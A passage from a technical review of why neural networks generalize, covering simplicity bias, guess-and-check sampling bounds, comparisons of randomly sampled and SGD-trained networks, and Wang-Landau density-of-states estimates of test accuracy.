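Mingard and colleagues also used tanh networks to change the bias toward simple functions, by increasing the standard deviation of the random weights from 1 to 8 (in the paper's units). They estimate that even at 8, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. That bias was still too weak for good generalization on simple targets, and the networks typically learned functions more complex than the target. With a standard deviation of 1, the most common function was typically simpler than the target.

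Such a huge bias can be too small because complex functions are so numerous. *A brief note on simplicity bias* points out that a distribution can favor each simple outcome over each complex one and still make a complex outcome likely. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. Mingard and colleagues found roughly this at a standard deviation of 1, and ReLU networks behave similarly. If each function's probability were proportional to $2^{-0.8K}$ instead, each level's total probability would be proportional to $2^{0.2K}$. The total probability of functions 100 bits more complex would then be about a million times as high, although each one would be $2^{80}$ times less likely.

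The preference for simplicity has to be strong enough to offset the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases. It can also be too strong, because a network that hardly ever computes complex functions will have trouble learning them when the data require it.

Mingard and colleagues also tested the role of the bias toward simple functions by discarding every learned function whose complexity exceeded a chosen limit. When a learner picked fitting functions uniformly at random, its error rose steadily as they raised the limit, because it could pick from more functions that fit the training data but were wrong elsewhere. The error of the strongly biased network hardly changed once the limit was above the target's complexity, because the network rarely learned the more complex functions even when they were allowed.

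They saw the same trends on real images, with networks of 200 units per layer trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR10 images. A wider weight distribution and more layers both worsened generalization. When they corrupted some of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank.

These experiments are better evidence for the simplicity bias than a correlation would be, because they change the bias and observe the effect. But the weight distribution also sets the starting point for training, so widening it can change how SGD moves as well as which functions are common. On the 7-bit problem, at least, the formula above accounted for the results at both widths without reference to how SGD moves.

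### How much data guess and check needs

Even if training resembles random sampling, it isn't obvious why a random network that fits the training data should do well on other data. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a network does do well under certain conditions. The paper analyzes guess and check, which means drawing random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly.

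Suppose a random draw computes the target function with probability $p$. The target fits any training set, so guess and check stops when it draws the target, if not sooner. It therefore tries at most about $1/p$ candidates, however many functions the network can express.

A bad candidate can slip through only by fitting all the training data by luck. If its error rate is at least $\epsilon$, it gets $N$ independent examples right with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^N$, which is less than $e^{-\epsilon N}$. With about $1/p$ candidates, the chance that a bad one passes is at most about $e^{-\epsilon N}/p$. To keep this chance below $\delta$, it is enough to have

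$$N \ge \frac{\ln(1/p)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

For example, take $p = 2^{-100}$, an error rate of 5 percent and 99 percent confidence. Then $\ln(1/p)$ is 69.3 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 4.6, so

$$N \ge \frac{69.3+4.6}{0.05} \approx 1{,}480.$$

About 1,500 examples are enough. The theorem that Buzaglo and colleagues state has slightly larger constants and gives about 1,700.

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$, but the number of guesses grows with $1/p$ itself. For $p=2^{-100}$, guess and check could need about $10^{30}$ guesses, far too many for any computer. For $p=2^{-200}$, it could need about $10^{60}$ guesses, although the number of examples would rise only to about 2,900. The argument explains how a random solution could generalize, but guess and check is not a practical way to find one.

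The same calculation works in terms of volume. The target occupies a share $p$ of the weight space, and no training example removes any of it. Each example removes, on average, at least 5 percent of the remaining volume occupied by bad functions, those with an error rate above 5 percent. After about 1,480 examples, the bad functions' remaining volume is on average at most a hundredth of the target's. Bad functions may still far outnumber good ones at that point, but they occupy very little volume.

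The argument gives a useful guarantee only if the target function has a much larger probability than the average function. If all functions were equally likely, $p$ in the 7-bit problem would be $2^{-128}$, and the formula would require almost 1,900 examples, but only 128 different inputs exist.

The same reasoning works with $P(S)$, the probability that a random network fits the training set, in place of $p$. $P(S)$ is at least as large as $p$, and the Gaussian process can estimate it for real data. Valle Pérez and colleagues trained a convolutional network on 10,000 MNIST images and obtained a bound of 13.4 percent on the test error. The actual error was 2.3 percent. On CIFAR10 the bound was 48.5 percent and the error 32 percent. The MNIST bound implies that $P(S)$ is roughly $10^{-620}$. If every labeling were equally likely, it would be about $10^{-3010}$. These bounds apply to randomly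 sampled networks, so using them for networks trained with SGD again assumes that SGD-trained networks behave like randomly sampled ones.

### Why a simple target is probable

Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, attributes simplicity bias to the difference between choosing a function at random and constructing one at random. Even when every step of a construction is uniformly random, it can produce some functions much more often than others.

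Berchenko's main example is a random Boolean formula, a tree of AND and OR gates whose inputs are variables or their negations. Building random trees until one fits the data is guess and check without a neural network. If the smallest tree that computes the target has $L$ gates and there are $n$ variables, a large random tree computes the target with a probability $p$ of at least about $(8n)^{-L}$. The logarithm of $1/p$ is then about $L\ln(8n)$, so the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the size of the smallest tree, not the size of the trees being guessed. Berchenko applies this to black-and-white images with 784 pixels. With a million training images, and ignoring constant factors, the procedure avoids overfitting if some tree with up to a few hundred thousand gates computes the target.

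Buzaglo and colleagues make a similar argument for neural networks, based on the idle units described earlier. They suppose that a narrow network, the teacher, labels every input correctly. The student is a wider network of the same depth, and each of its weights takes one of a fixed number of values, including zero, with equal probability. A student computes the same function as the teacher if some of its units copy the teacher's and the rest are idle.

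One example is a network with 20 inputs, one layer of 40 units, and 881 weights and constants that are each −1, 0 or 1. If five units are enough for the target, the student can copy the teacher with the right values for the 105 numbers that feed into five of its units and the 41 numbers in the output layer, where the other 35 units must have weights of zero. The remaining 735 numbers can take any value, so the probability of drawing such a student is at least $3^{-146}$. By the formula above, about 3,300 examples are enough for 5 percent error with 99 percent confidence, although there are more than a million possible inputs. If all functions were equally likely, the formula would give about 14.5 million examples.

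A wider student still needs more examples, because every unused unit has to be disconnected. In an ordinary deep network, an unused unit must have a weight of zero to each of the teacher's units in the next layer. If each unit also has a scaling factor that multiplies its output, as in some common designs, a single zero switches the whole unit off, so the student needs fewer examples. The number then depends mainly on the number of weights in the teacher and grows only linearly with the width of the student.

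The theorem gives a guarantee only if a sufficiently narrow teacher exists and the weights take a limited number of values. Buzaglo and colleagues have a version for networks with one hidden layer and continuous weights. It assumes instead that the training points lie some distance from the boundaries where the teacher's units and final output change sign. Madhow and Wang's later theorem covers deeper networks with continuous weights, but it also assumes that a small network explains the data.

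Nobody knows how small a teacher network can be and still fit a real dataset. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small it would have to be for their bound to match the accuracy of standard networks on ImageNet. For a ResNet18 with 30 percent error, the teacher could have one eighth as many channels in each layer, or about 241,000 weights in all. For a ResNet50 with 25 percent error, it could have one twentieth as many channels, or about 159,000 weights. Networks of this size can compute very complicated functions, so it isn't absurd to assume that such a small teacher exists. But the assumption is hard to check, because ordinary training may fail to find a narrow solution even if there is one.

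## Guess-and-check training on two-class image tasks

The Oxford group relied on infinitely wide networks because nobody can draw finite ones at random until one fits 10,000 images. With only a few training images, this guess-and-check method works on an ordinary network. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) reported that networks found this way had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. They proposed the volume hypothesis to explain this result.

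### Drawing networks until one fits

Chiang and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights. The task was to distinguish two classes of MNIST or CIFAR10 images, using 2 to 32 training images. For each guess, they drew every weight uniformly from −1 to 1, and they measured the test accuracy of the networks that fit all the training images.

According to a talk about the paper, *Loss landscape is all you need* used guess and check to test whether networks generalize only because gradient-based training avoids bad solutions. If so, guess and check should do badly, since it accepts the first network that fits. The LeNet was easily large enough to overfit, and according to the talk, it could fit the training images while misclassifying 10,000 test images.

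Guessed networks nevertheless did far better than the 50 percent expected from counting functions, and much better than linear models.

### The cost of guessing

A classifier that flips a coin for each image labels all $n$ images correctly with probability $2^{-n}$. It fits 16 images once in 65,536 tries and 32 images once in about 4.3 billion, so collecting 2,000 networks takes about 131 million draws for 16 images and about 8.6 trillion for 32. Each additional image doubles the number of draws needed. More classes also require more draws. A classifier that chooses evenly among ten classes would fit 16 images once in $10^{16}$ tries.

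However, many random networks give almost every image the same label, so with very few training images they can fit less often than coin flips would. With more images, they can fit much more often. Peleg and Hein (2024) reran the experiment in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, and in some runs guessed networks fit 128 images of zeros and sevens. Coin flips would need about $3.4\times10^{38}$ tries to do this once, which would take about $10^{22}$ years at a billion tries per second, so random networks must produce this labeling vastly more often than chance. We would expect this if simple functions are much more probable than complex ones and a fairly simple function separates zeros from sevens.

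Even so, the compute required rises too quickly for guess and check to reach normal dataset sizes, so most of the evidence from direct guessing comes from two-class problems with at most 32 training images.

### Comparing networks with equal loss

Chiang and colleagues wanted to compare guessed and trained networks that fit the data equally well. Training accuracy can't distinguish them, because it is 100 percent for all of them, and the ordinary training loss is misleading. With two classes, the loss on one image is

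$$\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right),$$

where $m$ is the score of the correct class minus the score of the wrong one. The network is right whenever this score gap is positive. In a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 multiplies every score gap by 10 and leaves every classification unchanged. A gap of 1 becomes a gap of 10, and the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.000045. Anyone can therefore make the loss of a perfectly fitting network as low as they like without improving it.

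To prevent this, Chiang and colleagues scaled the weights of each layer to a standard size in both guessed and trained networks before computing the loss. They sorted the networks into bins by this normalized loss and compared the test accuracy of the two methods within each bin. On both MNIST and CIFAR10, guessed and trained networks in the same bin had very similar test accuracy. Accuracy was higher in the bins with lower loss, even though every network fit the training images perfectly.

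This result depends heavily on the bins. Chiang and colleagues say in their talk that without them SGD would do "much much better," because most guessed networks have higher normalized losses. Suppose that networks in a low-loss bin get 95 percent of test images right and networks in a high-loss bin get 80 percent, whichever method produced them. If 90 percent of guessed networks fall into the high-loss bin and 90 percent of trained networks fall into the low-loss bin, guessed networks average 81.5 percent and trained networks 93.5 percent, a 12-point gap even though the two methods have the same accuracy within each bin.

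The volume hypothesis is about the typical network that fits the data, and the typical guessed network has a high normalized loss. Comparing networks within loss bins therefore removes part of the difference between SGD and random sampling that the hypothesis has to explain. Even a perfect match within bins would suggest that SGD's advantage comes from reaching lower normalized losses, which random sampling typically doesn't do.

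### Searches that use no gradients

For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used two other gradient-free methods that need less computation than guess-and-check. Pattern search changes one weight at a time. Random greedy search tries random points near the best solution found so far. Both generalized about as well as SGD.

Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that these larger runs don't directly support the volume hypothesis. Both methods improve a network step by step from a starting point, so their results depend on which solutions they can reach from there. They might find a small basin near that point more often than a large one far away, so the runs can't show what most of the fitting networks are like. The runs are still evidence that good generalization doesn't require gradients, as Huang and colleagues had already found with two of their 13 optimizers.

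### A rerun with standard starting weights

Peleg and Hein suspected that the 2023 comparison had put SGD at a disadvantage. They trained LeNets with 43,746 weights on 16 MNIST images, eight zeros and eight sevens, and tested them on all 2,008 test images of these digits. With each method, they collected 2,000 networks that fit the 16 images. SGD made 60 passes through the data with two images per batch and a fixed learning rate, without weight decay or data augmentation.

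They began with the original distribution of starting weights, uniform between −1 and 1. SGD averaged 83.6 percent test accuracy and guess and check averaged 82.8 percent. They then switched to Kaiming initialization, a standard method that gives smaller starting weights to units with more inputs. SGD's accuracy rose to 96.3 percent, while guess and check stayed about the same. On 2,008 test images, that is about 74 mistakes for SGD and about 345 for guess and check.

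These averages don't use bins, so the near tie with the original starting weights doesn't fit well with Chiang and colleagues' remark that SGD would do much better without bins. The two groups may have run SGD differently, for example for different lengths of time. Either way, SGD has a clear advantage over all guessed networks once its starting weights are suitable.

Rescaling a layer doesn't change which class gets the higher score, so guess and check hardly depends on the scale of the weights and gained no particular benefit from the [−1, 1] range. SGD improved greatly when Peleg and Hein shrank the range to [−0.2, 0.2]. They found the same pattern with 4 and 32 training images, with the harder pair of digits 3 and 5, and with two pairs of CIFAR10 classes (birds and ships, deer and trucks).

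### Why large starting weights stop SGD early

SGD changes the weights in proportion to the slope of the loss. For the loss above, the slope with respect to the score gap has size

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

It is close to 1 when an image is badly misclassified, one half when the score gap is zero, and almost zero when the gap is large and positive. Training on an image therefore nearly stops once the gap is large, whether because the network separates the classes well or only because its weights are large.

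Drawing weights evenly from [−1, 1] makes the scores at the start roughly 1,100 times as large as with Kaiming initialization, ignoring the constants. Kaiming initialization usually gives the weights into a unit with $n$ inputs a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/n}$. Weights drawn evenly from [−1, 1] have a standard deviation of 0.577, which is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{n/6}$. The units in the five layers of Peleg and Hein's LeNet have 25, 150, 256, 120 and 84 inputs, so the factors are about 2.0, 5.0, 6.5, 4.5 and 3.7, and their product is about 1,100.

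If the network classifies an image correctly by a score gap of 0.02, the slope is about 0.495, so SGD keeps adjusting the weights to fit it. If all the scores are 1,100 times as large, the gap is 22 and the slope is about $3\times10^{-10}$. Larger weights also amplify the slope's effect on the weights in other layers, but only by up to several hundred times in this network, while the slope drops by a factor of more than a billion. Peleg and Hein tracked the size of the gradient during training and confirmed that it collapsed once the network fit the training images.

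With the original starting weights, SGD nearly stopped once it had classified all 16 images correctly. Its decision boundary, where the two scores are equal, could remain very close to some training images. With smaller starting weights, SGD continues after correcting the last mistake, and the images nearest to being misclassified affect the weights most. The slope of the loss is about 40 times as large for an image with a score gap of 1 as for one with a gap of 5. Continued training therefore tends to move the boundary away from the closest images.

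Wider margins don't seem to explain all of SGD's advantage. Peleg and Hein also stopped SGD after a single pass from a Kaiming start, when its normalized losses were still similar to those of guessed networks. The trained networks had better test accuracy on average, even within the same loss bin. So the match within bins that Chiang and colleagues reported depended on their starting weights. After full training from a Kaiming start, the two methods reach such different losses that few bins contain networks of both kinds, so they can hardly be compared within bins.

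### Training a guessed network further

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from 500 networks that guess and check had found with Kaiming-scaled weights. These networks already classified all 16 training images correctly. After SGD on the same images, their average test accuracy rose from 82.5 to 95 percent, and almost every network improved.

SGD could still change these networks' weights because perfect training accuracy doesn't mean zero loss. A guessed network can classify every training image correctly with only a small gap between the class scores, which leaves a positive loss and a useful gradient. Liu and colleagues' networks were first trained to fit random labels closely, and much of the damage remained after plain SGD on the true labels. A typical guessed solution is evidently much easier to improve than a network that has memorized random labels.

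After training with SGD, the networks that started from guessed weights, which already fit the data, had about the same distribution of losses and accuracies as networks that started from ordinary random weights.

This is strong evidence that SGD is biased toward some fitting networks over others. Both the guessed network and the improved one classify all 16 training images correctly. If SGD found typical fitting networks, randomly drawn ones would have had similar test accuracy. Peleg and Hein infer that the better networks occupy only a small part of the fitting volume. This inference holds for their small training sets, but that fraction could change with more data.

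### How normalization changes the width result

Chiang and colleagues also reported that guess and check improves as networks get wider. They took this as a sign that width increases the share of volume that good solutions occupy, which could explain why larger networks generalize better. Peleg and Hein found that this result depends on how one normalizes the loss.

Chiang and colleagues' normalization divides the score gap by each layer's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This norm is a poor guide to how strongly a layer can magnify differences between its inputs. For instance, a layer that passes on $k$ numbers unchanged doesn't magnify anything, but its Frobenius norm is $\sqrt{k}$, which is 2 when $k$ is 4 and 10 when $k$ is 100. Dividing by the norm would make the wider network's score gaps look five times smaller, although both layers pass their inputs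 on unchanged.

Peleg and Hein's alternative divides the score gap by the maximum rate at which the gap changes with the image. If the gap at an image is 6 and can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the decision boundary must be at least 3 units away. The exact maximum rate, called the Lipschitz constant, is hard to compute for a neural network, so they use the highest rate at any of the training and test images. That can be lower than the true maximum, so the result estimates the distance to the boundary but isn't a guaranteed minimum.

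The two measures change differently as networks get wider. Under the Frobenius normalization, a wider network can have a higher loss without its boundary being closer to the images. A wide network must then have a larger true margin to fall in the same loss bin as a narrow one, so the wide networks in that bin tend to be more accurate. This produces the improvement Chiang and colleagues saw. Under the Lipschitz normalization, the losses of guessed networks fall slightly with width while their average accuracy hardly changes, so networks of a given accuracy move into lower bins and accuracy within a fixed bin falls.

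Neither trend within bins shows that random sampling gets better or worse with width. Peleg and Hein prefer their own normalization, but they base their main conclusions on the average accuracy of all fitting networks, which involves no normalization.

### Width and depth in image classifiers

Peleg and Hein measured the effect of width on this average by shrinking the MNIST LeNet in steps from 43,746 weights to 269. At each size, they generated 100 fitting networks with each method, and repeated this with four sets of training images. SGD's accuracy increased with width in every case. The accuracy of guess and check stayed almost flat, apart from a small gain among the narrower LeNets on CIFAR10. The probability that a random network fits the training images also hardly changed.

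The flat line is notable in itself because the largest MNIST network has about 160 times as many weights as the smallest and can express many more functions that fit the training data but generalize poorly.

Width helped SGD but not guess and check, so Peleg and Hein attribute its benefit to SGD. They also trained the smallest network on 400 images, and it fit them all and generalized well. Good settings of its weights therefore exist, but SGD doesn't find them when trained on only a few images. Whether another training method could is an open question. If one could, good generalization might not require such large networks.

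Adding layers, by contrast, made guess and check do worse on every task. Peleg and Hein varied depth by starting from a LeNet with two convolutional layers, three fully connected layers and 4,753 weights, then repeatedly removing the largest remaining layer, down to a network with two layers and 198 weights. SGD largely compensated for the added depth on zeros and sevens, but it also lost accuracy on harder pairs of classes. Randomly sampled deeper networks were less likely to fit the training images, which suggests that their functions are more complex.

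Removing layers also reduces the number of weights, but size alone probably isn't the cause, because much larger changes in size made no difference to guess and check when only the width varied. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the harm from extra layers to the architecture. The Oxford group had also found that more layers weakened the simplicity bias of tanh networks and worsened their generalization.

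The same trends in width and depth appeared in a fully connected network and a small ResNet, and in the runs with 128 images of zeros and sevens. Peleg and Hein don't conclude that depth is harmful in general, because deep networks do very well with plenty of data. They suspect that deep guessed networks would too, but guess and check takes too much computation to test this. Pakman and colleagues later used binary weights and a different sampling method, and found that width helped random networks and depth had mixed effects, so neither trend holds for all networks.

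### Width and depth in matrix factorization

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Slutzky et al., 2025) studies matrix factorization, a problem simple enough for proofs. The aim is to recover an unknown matrix from limited information, such as some of its entries. The learner writes the matrix as a product of other matrices and adjusts these factors until the product agrees with the known information. This amounts to a network without ReLU, in which each factor holds the weights of one layer. The number of factors is the depth, and the size of the inner dimensions is the width. The paper also covers a version with a nonlinear function between the factors.

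Guess and check repeatedly draws all the factors at random until their product is close enough to the known data. Alexander and colleagues prove that it generalizes worse as width increases and better as depth increases, and their experiments confirm both effects. They describe the width result as the first proof, for a standard test problem, that guess and check is worse than gradient descent.

A small example shows how both effects can arise. Suppose that we know three entries of a matrix and want the fourth:

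$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & ?\end{pmatrix}.$$

The known entries allow any number in the missing position. But if the matrix has rank one, meaning its rows are multiples of each other, the missing entry must be 1. A learner that prefers low-rank matrices can therefore fill in the right value when the target has rank one.

Suppose the product multiplies a $2 \times k$ matrix by a $k \times 2$ matrix, and all their entries are independent and random with mean zero. Each entry of the product is a sum of $k$ random terms, so by the central limit theorem the four entries approach Gaussian distributions as $k$ grows. They are also uncorrelated, so in the limit they are independent. Guess and check redraws the factors until the product matches the three known entries, but in this limit those entries contain no information about the fourth, which is as random as if there had been no data. Gradient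 descent from small starting weights tends to find low-rank products, so it will tend to fill in a number near 1.

Depth creates a preference for low rank even without gradient descent. A random matrix stretches space more in one direction than in another, and these differences compound when we multiply many random matrices. For 2-by-2 matrices with independent Gaussian entries, each extra factor typically doubles the ratio between the product's largest and smallest stretch. After 20 factors the ratio is around a million, so the product is very nearly rank one. Almost all the draws that match the three known entries then have a fourth entry close to 1.

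Width and depth have opposite effects. If the inner dimensions are 100 instead of 2, the ratio takes about 140 additional factors to double, so a wide product must be much deeper before random sampling favors low rank.

Depth helps in this example because the target has rank one. If the missing entry were −1, the matrix would have rank two, and a deep product would strongly favor the wrong value. The effect of depth on guess and check therefore depends on whether the architecture's bias suits the target. This may be why depth helps in matrix factorization but hurt guess and check on Peleg and Hein's images.

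### When the data leave nothing open

Another theorem seems to contradict the result on width. Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, prove that randomly sampled networks have exactly zero error on new inputs once they fit enough examples. If the space of weights has dimension $d$ and the set of weights that reproduce the target exactly has dimension $d^*$, it is enough to have

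$$n = d - d^* + 1$$

examples. Each example with a numerical answer gives one equation for the weights. Such an equation typically lowers the dimension of the set of fitting weights by one, until practically only exact solutions remain.

The theorem assumes that the answers contain no noise, that some setting of the weights reproduces the target exactly, and that the network's functions are very smooth. The smoothness condition allows sigmoid and tanh units but excludes ReLU.

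In the 2-by-2 problem, the two factors have $4k$ weights in total. When $k$ is at least 2, the exact solutions form a set of dimension $4k-4$. The theorem therefore guarantees success with five general measurements, each a random combination of the entries, whatever the width. But a 2-by-2 matrix contains only four numbers, so four such measurements already determine it at any width. Width matters when the measurements are consistent with several matrices and only a preference for low rank can choose among them.

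Peleg and Hein's experiment is closer to this second situation. Sixteen labels, each marking an image as a zero or a seven, are far too few to determine how a network should classify 2,008 other images, so most of its accuracy on them must come from the biases of the architecture or the training method.

### How much of the 2023 claim holds up

On zeros and sevens, guess and check beats chance by about 33 percentage points and well-run SGD beats chance by about 46, so guess and check achieves roughly 70 percent of SGD's gain. SGD's advantage looks larger when measured by mistakes, since it makes fewer than a quarter as many. The rerun with standard starting weights contradicts the claim that guessed networks match SGD on these tasks.

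Peleg and Hein's results still support the weaker claim that an architecture can produce a good deal of generalization without SGD. They are more direct evidence for this than the Oxford group's MNIST comparison, because the networks have ordinary finite widths and their weights are actually drawn at random.

In their talk, Chiang and colleagues leave as a question for future work whether volume might also explain adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a network misclassify them. They show two decision boundaries, and the one with over 10,000 times the volume of the other is less robust.

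All these measurements come from very small training sets, which many different functions can fit. Pakman and colleagues found that SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrinks as the training set grows.

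## How test accuracy is distributed among networks that fit

With guess and check, nearly all of the sampled networks fail to fit the training data. Physicists face the same difficulty when they study rare states of a material. They solve it by moving between states in small steps, keeping a running estimate of how common each kind of state is, and steering toward the rare kinds. The same method can estimate how test accuracy varies among networks that fit several hundred images.

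### The Wang–Landau algorithm

The density of states $g(A,Q)$ is the number of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. There are too many settings to find $g(A,Q)$ by listing them all. A network with 100 weights, each either −1 or 1, has $2^{100}$ settings. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) calculates that checking one per nanosecond would take more than $10^{13}$ years.

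A random walk that flips a few weights at a time has a similar problem. If one combination of accuracies contains a million settings and another contains only one, a walk that accepts every flip will spend a million times as long in the first. Wang and Landau's 2001 paper *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm* pointed out that the walk would spend equal time in every combination if it visited each setting with a probability proportional to $1/g$. In the example, the walk would accept every proposed move into the single setting but only one in a million of the proposed moves out of it.

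This requires knowing $g$, so the algorithm estimates $g$ during the walk. It starts with an estimate of 1 for every combination and an update factor $f = e \approx 2.718$, then proceeds as follows:

1. Flip a few weights picked at random, and compute the accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$ of the new network.
2. Accept the change with probability
$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right),$$
using the current estimates of $g$. Otherwise, return to the old weights.
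3. Multiply the estimate of $g$ for the walk's current combination by $f$, and add one to the number of visits to that combination.
4. When the visits are spread almost evenly over the combinations, reset the visit counts to zero and replace $f$ with its square root. Wang and Landau treat the counts as even when the smallest is at least 80 percent of the average.
5. Stop when $f$ is very close to 1.

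Each visit to a combination raises its estimate, which makes the walk less likely to return there. If an estimate is too low compared with the others, the walk visits that combination too often until the estimate catches up. The visits even out only when the estimates have the right ratios.

The large initial factor lets the estimates quickly spread over many orders of magnitude. At first, each visit adds 1 to the logarithm of $g$, so 500 visits raise an estimate by a factor of $e^{500}$, or about $10^{217}$. Steps of this size are too coarse for an accurate result, so later stages use smaller ones. Taking the square root of $f$ halves the step in the logarithm. Pakman and colleagues stopped after 17 halvings, when the step was about 0.000008.

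Wang and Landau tested the algorithm on the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. On a 32 by 32 grid, their estimate of the logarithm of $g$ differed from the exact values by 0.035 percent on average. On a 256 by 256 grid, the free energy they computed from $g$ was within 0.0008 percent of the exact result. The larger grid has 65,536 magnets, which is almost the number of weights in the smallest network Pakman and colleagues studied. However, each magnet interacts only with its neighbours, whereas changing one weight in a network can alter the effect of thousands of others, so the algorithm may be less accurate for networks.

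The original walk counted states by energy alone. In *Determining the density of states for classical statistical models*, Wang and Landau also used a walk that tracks two quantities at once. Counting networks by both training and test accuracy requires this kind of walk. Mele and colleagues applied the algorithm to networks with binary weights but counted them only by training error, so their results don't show how the networks that fit the training data generalize.

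### Walkers that exchange networks

A single walk over a wide range of accuracies can take a very long time, so Pakman and colleagues split the range into overlapping windows and ran one walker in each. In one case, four walkers together covered test accuracies from 62 to just under 72 percent. Each had a window about 4 points wide, half of which overlapped with the next walker's window. Each walker estimates only the ratios between values of $g$, so its curve for $\log g$ can be too high or too low by a constant. Pakman and colleagues shifted the curves up or down until they matched as closely as possible where the windows overlap.

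A walker confined to one window can get stuck in a small part of weight space, so the walkers sometimes exchange networks. Suppose that walker 1 has network $w$, walker 2 has network $w'$, and both networks lie in the overlap of the two windows. The standard rule accepts the exchange with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{g_1(w)\,g_2(w')}{g_1(w')\,g_2(w)}\right),$$

where $g_1(w)$ is walker 1's current estimate for the combination of accuracies that $w$ has. This keeps each walker's visits balanced and lets a network travel through the whole range.

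The walkers could also visit networks that misclassified up to five training images, which let them move from one perfect fit to another through networks that fit slightly less well. If every route between two groups of perfect fits passes through networks with more than five mistakes, the walkers might find only one of the groups, and uniform visit counts wouldn't show that they had missed the other.

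Each step takes a lot of computation because it requires computing accuracy on the full training set and the full test set of 10,000 images. The longest run took 969 million steps per walker and 645 hours, or almost four weeks. But a classifier that guessed uniformly among ten classes would need about $10^{600}$ tries to fit the 600 training images in that run.

### Small networks whose typical solutions beat training

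Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used the algorithm to compare trained networks with typical ones. The task was to tell apart two spiral arms of points in the plane, with 20 training points from each arm. The networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight units. For each value $L$ of the training loss, Zhang computed the average test accuracy of all networks with that loss, weighted by volume:

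$$\bar Q(L) = \frac{\sum_Q Q\,g(L,Q)}{\sum_Q g(L,Q)}.$$

In eight comparisons at equal training loss, networks trained with Adam reached 71 to 78 percent test accuracy, while the volume-weighted average was 83 to 87 percent. Peleg and Hein later found the opposite on 16 images, where networks trained with SGD had clearly higher test accuracy than those found by guess and check.

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to larger networks and real data. The networks' weights vary continuously within $\pm 2/\sqrt{W}$, where $W$ is the network's width. For all but the smallest networks, Yang, Zhang and colleagues replaced the random flips with the particle simulation that Zhang, Shang and colleagues later used to study grokking. In this simulation, one forward and backward pass gives the force on every weight, whereas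 their step-by-step version needed a new evaluation after changing each weight.

Test accuracy changes in jumps, so it doesn't provide the slopes needed to calculate the force. Yang and colleagues therefore used a smoothed version, which differed from the actual accuracy by less than 1.5 percent after the early part of the simulation.

They compared the typical network at each training loss with 40 to 200 trained networks, after tuning the learning rate and batch size. The table gives their results at low training loss.

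| Task | Training examples | Weights | Typical network compared with trained ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two spirals | 40 points | 116 in the smallest network | Much higher accuracy |
| House prices | 730 houses | 6,661 | Lower test loss |
| MNIST digits | 250 images | 362 | 76% accuracy instead of 68% |
| Deer and frogs from CIFAR10 | 2,500 images | 43,604 | Higher accuracy |
| Electrical properties of polymers | about 450 polymers | 38,501 | Slightly lower or equal test loss |

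Yang and colleagues call this the high-entropy advantage, because physicists define entropy as the logarithm of the volume of a set of states. In the polymer task, they used a large pretrained language model to turn each chemical formula into a list of numbers, which a small network took as input. They varied only the small network's weights, so the result is only weak evidence about the volume of solutions in a whole language model.

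The 76 percent figure for MNIST was checked with an ordinary particle simulation, which doesn't push the weights away from combinations they have already visited. Test accuracy slowly rose toward the same value. It rose even among moments when the training loss was between 0.040 and 0.041, so the improvement didn't come only from fitting the training data better. This is good evidence that typical networks in this small example generalize better than the ones SGD finds.

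The typical network's advantage shrank as width increased on house prices, MNIST, polymers and a spiral task. For the spiral task, Yang and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on 250 points to predict a number from a point's position in a spiral pattern. They compared the typical network with ones trained by Adam because SGD did much worse on this task. They increased the width from 30 to 1,000 units, and the advantage vanished in the widest network, which has just over a million weights.

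In the widest network, trained solutions performed about as well on test data as typical solutions at the same loss, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The narrow networks are harder to explain, because training reached worse solutions than typical ones at the same loss. Most of their low-loss solutions, by volume, generalize fairly well, but SGD evidently doesn't sample that volume evenly.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues found a much larger advantage in transformers that grok. They also turned the sampling method into an experimental training method called WanD. On modular addition, WanD took about as long as AdamW and generalized about as well, with almost none of the usual delay between memorizing and generalizing. The generalizing networks it found often had large weights, which is evidence against the theory that grokking happens only because the weights shrink to the right size.

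### Typical solutions with 30, 300 and 600 images

Peleg and Hein found a clear advantage for SGD, while Yang and colleagues found an advantage for typical networks. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the size of the training set explained the difference, so they varied it while keeping the networks the same.

The base network has one convolutional layer, a layer of 64 units and an output layer, with 75,958 weights. The deeper network adds a second convolutional layer (76,282 weights), and the wider one has 128 units instead of 64 (151,862 weights). All weights are −1 or 1. Each training set has 30, 300 or 600 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, with the same number from each of the ten classes.

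For each case, they estimated how many perfectly fitting networks there are at each test accuracy. The counts fall so quickly on both sides of the peak that a network drawn at random from these would almost certainly have a test accuracy near it. They compared the accuracy at the peak with the accuracies reached by gradient descent on the full training set and by SGD on small batches. Both methods used BinaryConnect, which computes the network's outputs with binary weights but applies the training updates to stored real-valued weights.

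For the base network on MNIST, the typical random solution had a test accuracy of 28.5 percent with 30 training images, 66.6 percent with 300 and 75.0 percent with 600. Full-batch gradient descent reached 58.7, 83.2 and 88.5 percent, so the gap shrank from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points.

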